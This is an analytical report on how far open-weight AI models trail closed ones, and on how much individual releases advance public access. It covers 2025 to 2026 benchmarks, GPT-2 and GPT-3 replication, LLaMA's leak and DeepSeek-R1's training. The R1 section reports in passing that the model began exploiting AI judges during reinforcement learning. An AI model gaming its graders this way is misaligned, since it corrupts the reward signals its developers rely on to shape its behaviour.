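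Poor hosting is unlikely to explain V4 Pro's result. CAISI ran the model on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, after checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. The pattern could come from training for the tests or from a real weakness in the skills that ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench measure. Eight months is also the gap CAISI found between the American and Chinese frontiers generally. That gap can stand in for one between closed and open-weight models here because V4 Pro is open-weight and the leading American models are closed.

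Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails closed models range from no lag to Raschka's 95 days. Taken at face value, its launch benchmarks put it level with closed models launched 7 to 49 days earlier, though scaling01 doubts, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, that these benchmarks are enough to settle the matter. K3 may score above Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's agentic tests, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks.

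Part of the difference for K3 is the wait for its weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the launch on 16 July and a plan to publish the weights on 27 July, 11 days later. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a similar delay. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) described trying the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, when the company was promising the weights by 4 November. Counting from 23 October would cut Raschka's lag from 64 days to 52, but K3.1 Pro was still a closed model during those 12 days.

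The two Artificial Analysis indices also give different results. K3.1 Pro is level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. Willison reports that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, while Fable 5.1 scored 53. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in the Intelligence Index from version to version, which keeps it useful for comparing new models but means that scores from different versions can't be compared. yaroslavvb avoided this problem by using one version for all dates. That version is built on the hard tests of 2026, so the models of 2023 all score near the bottom, in a partly random order.

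The lag in a particular skill can differ from the overall lag. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI, and by four to five months on a set of hacking tasks from AISI.

All these lags start when a closed model goes on sale, which is the right starting point for measuring what the public can obtain. But a developer can finish a model long before selling it, and some models never go on sale. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic's Mythos, the model on which Fable is based, finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Fable 5 came out. These delays make the lags too short for comparing how advanced the laboratories are, although open-weight developers may also hold finished models back.

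### What a lag says about a release

The lag is how long a capability is available only from closed services. On Raschka's scale, Claude Fable 5.1 reached the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro at the start of September 2026, and for the next 64 days only closed services offered a model that good. The wait is longer for people without the hardware to run K3.1 Pro. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

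How far a release advances public access depends on when the next equal open-weight model would have come out, and the lag behind closed models doesn't measure that. Suppose an open-weight model comes out six months after an equal closed one. If the next equal open-weight model was a year away, the release advanced public access by twelve months, twice the lag. If a rival was going to publish one a month later, the release advanced access by only one month.

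The two quantities are connected by a simple sum:

lag without the release = lag with the release + counterfactual advance.

The public would have waited 18 months after the closed model in the first case and seven months in the second, but observers see only the six-month lag. The lag is therefore not an upper limit on the advance, because the sum on the left can be arbitrarily large. It isn't a lower limit either, because the advance can be zero. Amazon Ergo had a lag of 175 days when its weights came out on 1 December, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been public for almost four weeks and scores 337 on the Progress Index to Ergo's 323. By that measure, Ergo did not raise the public capability floor, though it did give a better model to organisations that can't or won't use Chinese ones.

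On 3 December the best open-weight model from any country was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Without the Chinese models, the lag would have been 84 days longer, which is a rough estimate of what Chinese open-weight releases together had added on that date. The estimate is probably too low if Amazon learned from those releases when it built Ergo, and too high if an American developer would have published something better without them.

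## How quickly the next open model arrives

We can work out replacement times from past releases by counting the days from each record-setting open-weight model until a different developer released an open-weight model that matched or beat it. A developer's own next version doesn't count, because if the developer had kept the first model closed, it might have kept the next one closed too.

### The record from May 2025 to April 2026

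Epoch AI lists a score, a release date and usually the type of access for each model on its Capabilities Index. It doesn't publish replacement times, so the ones below are new calculations from its May 2026 data. Each model in the first column scored higher than every earlier open-weight model.

| Record-setting model | Released | Score (uncertainty range) | First better model from another developer | Replacement time |
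|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 (139.2–148.2) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 58 days |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 129 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 (143.3–152.5) | Kimi K2.5 | 57 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | GLM-5.1 | 70 days |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 (147.6–157.1) | Kimi K2.6 | 13 days |

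The median wait is 58 days and the average is 65. The pace was similar in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B led for 58 days before Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B narrowly passed it. If replacement time is a fair guide, a typical record-setting release makes that level of capability public about two months sooner than it otherwise would be.

### A fraction of a point can halve the wait

The longest wait in the table, 129 days, is also the least certain. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental version of V3.2, came within 0.6 points of Qwen3-235B-Thinking after 66 days, and Kimi K2 Thinking came within 0.2 points after 104 days. The uncertainty ranges are about ten points wide, so either model could have been as good as Qwen3. Counting a near-tie as a match would shorten the wait to 66 days.

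The scores also change as more test results come in. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, V3.2-Exp scores 144.99 and Qwen3 scores 144.77. That 0.22-point difference splits the 129 days into waits of 66, 38 and 25 days. The table below repeats the calculation with the September scores. Its last column shows how long it took a second rival, from a third company, to match or beat the record-setting model.

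| Record-setting model | Score (90% interval) | First rival to match it | Days to first rival | Days to second rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 142.0 (140.0–143.4) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 58 | 162 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 66 | 104 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 145.0 (142.5–146.8) | Kimi K2 Thinking | 38 | 135 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 (143.6–147.5) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 97 |
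| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 (144.8–147.7) | Kimi K2.5 | 57 | 73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 (146.7–149.4) | GLM-5.1 | 70 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 150.9 (149.3–152.0) | Kimi K2.6 | 13 | 115 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 (149.4–152.6) | GLM-5.2 | 57 | 102 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | Kimi K3 | 41 | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | none by 1 September | more than 36 | unknown |

Epoch AI dates a model from its first release in any form. For Kimi K3, the table instead uses 27 July, the date the weights were due.

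The median wait for the first rival is still 57 days, but the average falls to 47 because the September scores add several short-lived records. Every model's interval except Kimi K3's overlaps with that of the model before it. Overlap doesn't prove that two models are equal, but most of these records may not be real improvements.

A stricter count includes a new record only when the model's whole interval lies above the previous leader's. Only DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K3 qualify, with gaps of 162, 152 and 111 days between them. By this count, the public capability floor clearly rose only about every four to five months. The shorter waits are still the better guide to how far a release advanced public access, because a rival only has to match the release, not clearly beat it.

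### Other indexes pick other leaders

How the models rank also depends on who tests them. Kimi K2 Thinking became the leading open-weight model on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2025) as soon as it came out, but it never led in Epoch AI's May data. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Z.AI's GLM-4.7 led the open models after Artificial Analysis replaced three of the tests in its index. But in Epoch AI's September data, GLM-4.7 scored about 2.5 points below DeepSeek-V3.2, which was already public.

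Kimi K2.6 lasted 57 days in the September table. But in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied with it at 54 points within a week, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the same week, scored 52. Epoch AI's September data don't include MiMo V2.5 Pro, and missing scores for any strong open model can make the replacement times in the tables too long.

### Releases that leave the floor where it was

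OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, eleven days after Qwen3-235B-Thinking came out. In the May data it scores 140.8, five points below Qwen3 and also below DeepSeek-R1-0528. On this index, gpt-oss-120b therefore did not raise the general level of capability available to the public, though it may have done so in particular fields.

It could still have helped people who couldn't run Qwen3. A release that matters little to everyone else can still improve on the best model that modest hardware can run. In August 2026, for example, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point below GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters and had come out two months earlier (Willison, 2026).

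A new record-setting model may be of little use to people with small budgets. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that an average test task cost $0.94 with Kimi K3, $0.32 with GLM-5.2 and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Kimi K3, level by level

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as one of the largest open-weight models ever, with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the model beat every other open-weight model in independent tests of intelligence, agentic tasks and coding. It leads GLM-5.2 by 5.3 points, the largest step in the September table.

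Replacement time measures how long that lead lasted only at the very top. Rivals matched much of it sooner:

| Levels on Epoch AI's index | First open rival at that level | Days after K3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 152.0 to 154.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 4 |
| 154.4 to 155.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 17 |
| 155.2 to 157.3 | none by 1 September | more than 36 |

For a task that needs a level of 154, K3 was only four days ahead of DeepSeek. Averaged over all the levels it added, K3 was at least 19 days ahead, but that figure may be too high because the September data don't record which models are open. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max reached 156.4 on 2 August, and if its weights were public by then, all but one point of K3's lead lasted less than a week.

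Z.AI's GLM-5.3 also came out in August, but Epoch AI hadn't scored it by 1 September, so these data can't show whether it ended K3's lead. Raschka's figures do show that K3's replacement time on the Progress Index was at most 127 days. K3's 95-day lag runs back to 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so K3 scored no higher than GPT-5.5. No closed model reached Amazon Ergo's score until 9 June, so Ergo scored higher than GPT-5.5 and therefore higher than K3. If no rival had reached K3's top levels before Ergo, K3's average advance would be about 56 days.

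Another way to estimate the advance is to project from how fast rivals were already improving. In July, scaling01 estimated that Z.AI was gaining 16.2 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that pace, Z.AI would have gone from GLM-5.2's score to K3's by mid-October, 79 days after K3's weights came out. This projection is crude, but unlike replacement time, it could not have been influenced by K3's release.

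In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz points out that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. This also suggests that K3 was not far ahead of its time, but it is weaker evidence because Moonshot's own earlier releases helped set that trend.

K3's advance in a particular skill could be quite different. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 was far behind the best closed models in mathematics and in British cyber tests. But it also reports that NIST, the US standards institute, found K3 better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, previously the best open model for them.

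### Kimi K3.1 Pro and an unfinished wait

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, may be an even larger step. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. According to 佘, the gap had previously been 12 points, so the best earlier open-weight model must have scored about 46.

K3 scored 44 on the same version of the index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). K3.1 Pro therefore scored 11 points higher than K3 but only about nine points higher than the best open model already available. Another open model must have passed K3 by 23 October, so K3's replacement time on this index was at most 88 days.

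The size of the step varies greatly between tasks. Franzen lists these results from Artificial Analysis:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |

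K3.1 Pro was a much larger advance for agents working through long programming tasks than for help with physics. A large gain over K3 can also overstate what the release added. On Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, K3.1 Pro scored 23 points higher than K3 but only seven points higher than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

Amazon Ergo fell short of K3.1 Pro, which was still the open leader on 3 December, 29 days after its weights came out. That isn't an unusually long wait yet, since seven of the nine finished waits in the September table were longer. If no rival has matched K3.1 Pro by the middle of January 2027, the wait will be longer than any of those nine.

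The closed frontier took 84 days to go from Ergo's level to K3.1 Pro's. If Amazon improved at the same pace, it would match K3.1 Pro in late February, 111 days after the weights came out. This is a rough estimate of how much longer the wait could be, and a Chinese developer could easily get there first.

Leaving unfinished waits out of the averages makes replacement look faster than it is, because the longest waits are the most likely to be unfinished. Treating the 29 days as final would have the same effect. One simple correction is to divide the total time that all leaders have spent in front, including the current one, by the number of replacements so far. For the September table, that is 461 days divided by nine, or 51 days instead of 47. This correction assumes that a leader is equally likely to lose its place on any day, so it can't be used to judge whether K3.1 Pro is exceptional.

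### Successors that learned from the release

Most of the waits in these tables are long enough that the next developer could have fine-tuned its model on the leader's outputs. If it did, the replacement time understates the advance.

Records of training compute can indicate how much of a model's training was done before the release of the model it overtook. DeepSeek-V3.2 overtook Kimi K2 Thinking after 25 days. Epoch AI gives the same compute estimate for V3.2 as for V3.2-Exp, which came out before K2 Thinking, so DeepSeek had probably finished most of the training before K2 Thinking's release. The evidence is less certain for Kimi K2.5, which overtook V3.2. If Moonshot built it on the original Kimi K2 from July 2025, about half of its training compute predates V3.2. But even a small amount of fine-tuning at the end can improve a model's scores considerably, so the share of compute used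 by a given date doesn't measure how much the model had learned by then.

In the extreme case, the first rival would never have matched the record without the release, and the public would have had to wait for the second rival. In the September table, the second rival took a median of 102 days, compared with 57 for the first. The typical estimate would therefore not quite double, as long as the second rival was independent of the release. If the second rival also learned from it, the true advance could be even longer.

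The difference can be much larger for individual releases. Excluding Moonshot's models raises GLM-5.1's replacement time from 13 days to 115, but GLM-5.2's only from 41 to 45. A short replacement time is more convincing when several developers reach the same level at about the same time.

### Rivals that changed their plans

A release can also change when a rival publishes a model it has already built. Suppose the rival had planned to publish on day 50 and no one else would have published sooner, so the true advance is 50 days. If the rival hurries to answer the release and publishes on day 40, the replacement time is ten days too short. If it improves its model first and publishes on day 80, the replacement time is 30 days too long.

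Developers have some opportunity to time their launches around a rival's. Moonshot announced K3 and K3.1 Pro more than a week before publishing their weights, which gave other developers time to react. Three strong open models came out in the same week of April 2026, which may have been deliberate or a coincidence. The dates alone aren't enough to tell. Shifting a launch by a few days makes little difference to a two-month wait, but it could account for most of a 13-day wait.

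The error can be much larger when a release affects whether a rival publishes. If the release persuades a rival to open a model, as DeepSeek-R1 helped persuade Baidu, the true advance lasts until some other developer would have published an equal model anyway. If the release leads a rival to cancel its own, the public waits longer for a second model of that quality, and the replacement time overstates the first release's importance.

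## Reproducing GPT-3, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and never published its weights. DeepMind had a better model within seven months, and other companies followed, but they kept their models closed too. Nearly three years passed before anyone could download a general-purpose language model that was clearly as good.

### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI had already tried withholding a model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

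In August, two master's students at Brown University who had no previous experience with language models published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. OpenAI had kept its training data private, so the students collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They adapted the training code of Grover, a similar model, and used the text encoder that OpenAI had published with its smaller models. On most test datasets, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2.

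That month, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The work could still be frustrating. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes undocumented problems with Google's chips that took trial and error to solve.

OpenAI's caution therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months. If OpenAI would have published in November anyway, the students advanced access by about two and a half months, and OpenAI's final release added almost nothing. The students' contribution was also small in practice, because the 774-million-parameter version was already public and its text was almost as credible. In a survey that OpenAI cited, people gave that version's text a credibility score of 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for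 the full model's.

The students' dataset stayed in use longer than their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports close to 500,000 downloads of the dataset a month.

### GPT-3 and the first open imitations

GPT-3 was far more expensive to copy. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its general type. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Customers could use and fine-tune GPT-3 only through OpenAI's service.

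The table applies the same formula to the largest version of each later model.

| Model and developer | Weights available | Parameters | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Who could get the weights | As good as GPT-3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (EleutherAI) | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | 2% | Anyone | No |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | June 2021 | 6 billion | 5% | Anyone | No |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | February 2022 | 20 billion | 18% | Anyone | No |
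| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 175 billion | 100% | Approved researchers | Nearly |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 176 billion | 120% | Anyone, with limits on use | Not in English |
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI) | August 2022 | 130 billion | 100% | Approved applicants | Disputed |
| LLaMA (Meta) | February 2023, leaked in March | 65 billion | 170% | Approved researchers, then anyone | Yes |
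| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | 70 billion | 270% | Almost anyone | Yes |

EleutherAI set out to match GPT-3 and got about a fifth of the way there in compute. The cloud company CoreWeave provided 96 chips, on which the final training run took 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, tested the result against four versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold, and against a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta had published a few months earlier. These are some of the scores without worked examples in the prompt, leaving out the two smallest GPT-3 versions:

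| Test | GPT-J | Meta's 13B model | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 Curie (about 6.7B) | GPT-3 DaVinci (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | 68% | 71% | 72% | 69% | 75% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 52% | 55% | 54% | 51% | 59% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34% | 35% | 38% | 33% | 44% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17% | 27% | 26% | 20% | 41% |

GPT-J was about as good as Curie, a version of GPT-3 with a similar number of parameters. GPT-NeoX-20B fell between Curie and DaVinci, and was furthest behind DaVinci in general knowledge, but it beat the GPT-3 models at arithmetic, probably because its training data contained more equations.

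Meta's 13B model is a more relevant baseline for what the release added, because anyone could already download it. GPT-NeoX-20B did better in 22 of 32 evaluations, worse in four and about the same in six. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised its average score by about six points and Meta's by two. The improvement was modest, and three months later Meta published OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters, so GPT-NeoX-20B probably put researchers no more than three months ahead. Businesses gained more, because EleutherAI's licence allowed commercial use and, as *Transformer models* (2023) records, Meta's licence for OPT did not.

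### OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B

Meta built OPT-175B to reproduce GPT-3, with the same number of parameters. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes two months of training on 992 chips, during which hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the team swapped out over 100 machines. Meta published the team's logbook and code, but it released the largest model's weights only on request, to researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry.

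Without worked examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three, while results on some others were too erratic to interpret. With examples, it fell further behind on average. OPT-175B can fairly be called a near match, but the general public could not download it.

BLOOM was the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. BigScience, a collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face, trained it in 46 languages with a French public computing grant worth over $3 million. Training began in March 2022, before Meta announced OPT-175B, and BigScience had always planned to publish the weights, so BLOOM is unusually good evidence of what would have happened without OPT-175B. BLOOM came out ten weeks after OPT-175B, which suggests that Meta's release gave researchers a model of this size about that much sooner.

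Models similar in size to GPT-3 were not always as capable. Stanford University's HELM project tested these models under the same conditions, including on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. GPT-3 answered about 42% of the questions correctly, GLM-130B 34%, OPT-175B 32% and BLOOM 30%. Guessing would give 25%. OPT-175B did better than GPT-3 on many of HELM's other tests, so the gap was partly specific to academic knowledge. GLM-130B's developers had reported a score on the full exam one point above GPT-3's. Differences in prompts and questions may explain some of the conflict, but the results do not clearly show that GLM-130B matched GPT-3.

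### What held the others back

Ben Cottier studied this history in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which he researched mostly between April and August 2022. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it had the same basic design and purpose and took at least 10²³ operations to train. A model could meet this definition without performing as well as GPT-3, so he judged performance separately.

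The first model better than GPT-3 was DeepMind's Gopher. Its documentation dates it to December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, but DeepMind did not describe it publicly until a year later and never published the weights. Cottier counts OPT-175B, released 23 months after GPT-3, as the first equally good model with accessible weights. It was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks, which just met his threshold for "equally good", a threshold he calls somewhat arbitrary. He found nine other GPT-3-like models that preceded OPT-175B, and none of their developers had made the weights widely accessible.

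He lists GLM-130B among the models anyone could download, but elsewhere notes that its developers had to approve each request. In November 2022 he was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

Cottier's cost estimates help explain why so few organisations tried:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
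| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost of the final run fell sevenfold in two years, or about 2.7-fold a year. Much of the drop came from new chips that were up to six times as efficient. Meta could also use software and methods that others had published since 2020.

The main obstacle was compute, followed by engineering skill. Cottier estimated that with a total compute budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because that budget left almost no room for failed attempts. With $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience of training large models might have succeeded. Few small groups had that much money, so sponsorship mattered a great deal. Cottier was 85% confident that no academic group, volunteer collective or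 very small company had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model on its own.

Google and DeepMind had enough money and could have built such a model earlier, but they had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably larger models improve. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published its papers, someone else would have taken another six months to make the discovery, with a range of one to 18 months.

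OpenAI's other publication choices made less difference. EleutherAI saved about a month by copying the training settings in the GPT-3 paper. It lost about two months because nobody had published suitable training code, and another four weeks because it had to assemble its own data. Meta, which had more staff, lost only about two weeks because of the missing code. These are rough guesses, but even the largest is small compared with a wait of two or three years.

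EleutherAI claimed that OpenAI had done nearly all the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper. The paper did prompt rich companies to build similar models, but it did little for people who could run such a model but not build one. Rethink Priorities estimates that hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and resources to run a GPT-3-like model themselves once OPT-175B and BLOOM were available. Generating 150 million words with BLOOM would cost about $240 in computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's service, though setting up BLOOM might take a very good computer science graduate three months.

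### LLaMA and its leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies soon spread beyond Meta's control. For the general public, this report counts months from the date of the leak.

LLaMA was small for its ability. In 2022 DeepMind had found that developers were building models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that this finding cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 about threefold, and that a model with about 15 billion parameters would be enough. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which could run on a single data-centre chip, supported his calculation. Meta trained it on a trillion tokens, with a quarter of GPT-3's compute, and it scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on MMLU.

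The scores below come from the developers' own papers, and the models saw five worked examples in each prompt.

| Model | Weights public | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 34% |
| GPT-3 | Never | 44% |
| LLaMA 13B | March 2023 (leak) | 47% |
| LLaMA 65B | March 2023 (leak) | 63% |
| Falcon-40B | May 2023 | 55% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 69% |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | about 70% |

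LLaMA 65B scored almost 30 points higher than GPT-NeoX-20B and about 18 points higher than GLM-130B, even using the score that GLM-130B's developers reported. Google's Flan-T5, which anyone could download from October 2022, came closer, with 55%. Google had fine-tuned it on a large collection of tasks, many of them in exam format, and it was better suited to short answers than to open-ended writing. Someone who only needed answers to multiple-choice questions therefore gained much less from LLaMA than someone who needed a general-purpose model.

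#### The next independent model

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon-40B in late May, 83 days after the leak. It had started training the model in December 2022 on its own collection of web text, so it can't have relied on LLaMA's weights. Falcon-40B did not reach the level of LLaMA 65B. The institute's Falcon-180B, published 187 days after the leak, was probably the first model from a developer other than Meta to do so.

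By this measure, LLaMA advanced public access by about twelve weeks for MMLU scores between GPT-3's and Falcon-40B's, and by about six months for scores from there up to LLaMA 65B's. The average over the whole range is about four months. These estimates assume that MMLU is a fair measure of general ability, and they leave out Flan-T5.

The estimate covers everything Meta did with LLaMA. The leak alone may have mattered less, because Meta published Llama 2 in July. If Meta would have published Llama 2 without the leak, the leak advanced the highest levels by 137 days instead of 187. But the leak may have influenced Meta's decision, for example by showing how many people wanted to use such a model.

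The institute's decision to publish Falcon may not have been independent of LLaMA either. Without LLaMA, it might have trained the same model and kept it closed, as most developers of GPT-3-like models had done. In that case, LLaMA's advance was longer than twelve weeks, but we can't determine from the dates how much longer.

#### Successors that used LLaMA

Developers built many of the open models that appeared after March 2023 from LLaMA's weights, so those models are not useful evidence of what would have happened without it. *Transformer models* lists one from April 2023, for which volunteers in the OpenAssistant project fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA on conversations they had written. The project also made a version based on EleutherAI's Pythia, under a licence that allowed commercial use, so without LLaMA the volunteers could still have published an assistant, though probably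 a worse one.

Other developers learned from Meta's paper and didn't need the weights. The American company MosaicML designed MPT-7B, released in May, to match the smallest LLaMA and trained it from scratch in under ten days for about $200,000. If Meta had published only the paper, some of LLaMA's successors would therefore still have appeared.

#### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and let businesses use the weights too, except those with more than 700 million monthly users. A company that had avoided the leaked LLaMA weights for legal reasons could now build products on a better model. Falcon-180B matched Llama 2's MMLU score 50 days later, but it had two and a half times as many parameters, so Llama 2's lead lasted longer for anyone who couldn't afford to run the larger model.

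Llama 2 was clearly better than the GPT-3 of 2020. In Meta's own comparison, it came within about a point of GPT-3.5 on MMLU but fell far short of the 86% scored by GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

### Many could build it, but few would publish it

If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in May 2020, the public would have had that level of capability about 33 months before the LLaMA leak. The lead would have been three years if only downloads authorised by a developer count, since the first such model was Falcon-40B. It would still have been almost two years even if OPT-175B counts as GPT-3's equal and access on request is enough. By comparison, the median replacement time for record-setting open models in 2025 and 2026 was about two months.

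High costs only partly explain why GPT-3-like models became public more slowly than copies of GPT-2. When Meta released OPT-175B, it was one of at least ten such models besides GPT-3, and the only one whose weights outsiders could readily get. A forecast based on what rivals could afford would have predicted a publicly available equivalent far too early. For GPT-2, $50,000 of donated computing was enough to reproduce the model, so two students could decide to publish a copy.

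The public had waited 33 months for a model as good as GPT-3 when LLaMA leaked, but the leak shortened the wait by only twelve weeks if Falcon-40B's developer would have published its model anyway. By early 2023, better chips and training methods had brought GPT-3's level within reach of several developers at once, and only one of them had to publish for the public to obtain such a model.

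## DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, under a licence that allows almost any use, together with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. OpenAI had published neither for o1. R1 was the first open-weight model comparable to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and came out only 130 days after it. The first open-weight model as good as GPT-3 came almost three years after GPT-3. Other developers released models similar to R1 within weeks, but by then they could all study R1.

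### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model whose weights it had published in December 2024. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two reasoning models built on it. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, to test whether reinforcement learning alone could teach a model to reason, without worked solutions to imitate.

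The training of R1-Zero repeated the following cycle 10,400 times:

1. Take 32 questions whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks with test cases.
2. Have the model write 16 answers to each question, reasoning at length before giving a final answer.
3. Reward each answer by fixed rules, for a correct result and for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer.
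4. Compare each answer's reward with the average for the same question.
5. Adjust the weights so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely, with a limit on how far the model can change at once.

The comparison in the fourth step is the core of GRPO, the low-compute form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already published in 2024. It gives each answer a score called its advantage (unrelated to the counterfactual advance of a release):

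advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 answers) / their standard deviation.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to predict the rewards, which takes more memory and computing power.

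DeepSeek used simple rules rather than having another AI model grade the reasoning, because R1-Zero might have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. Under these rules, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, as it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches.

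R1-Zero was hard to read, though. It mixed English with Chinese and was poor at ordinary writing. DeepSeek made R1 in four further stages:

1. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a conversational style, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same way. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on several thousand of these.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
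3. It had the resulting model solve many more problems and kept the correct solutions. It then fine-tuned on about 600,000 of these and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by other AI models. DeepSeek used those judges only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them if training went on longer.

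| | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 78% | 47% | 25% |
| After stage 1 | 59% | 72% | 50% |
| After stage 2 | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| After stage 3 | 78% | 78% | 62% |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 80% | 83% | 88% |

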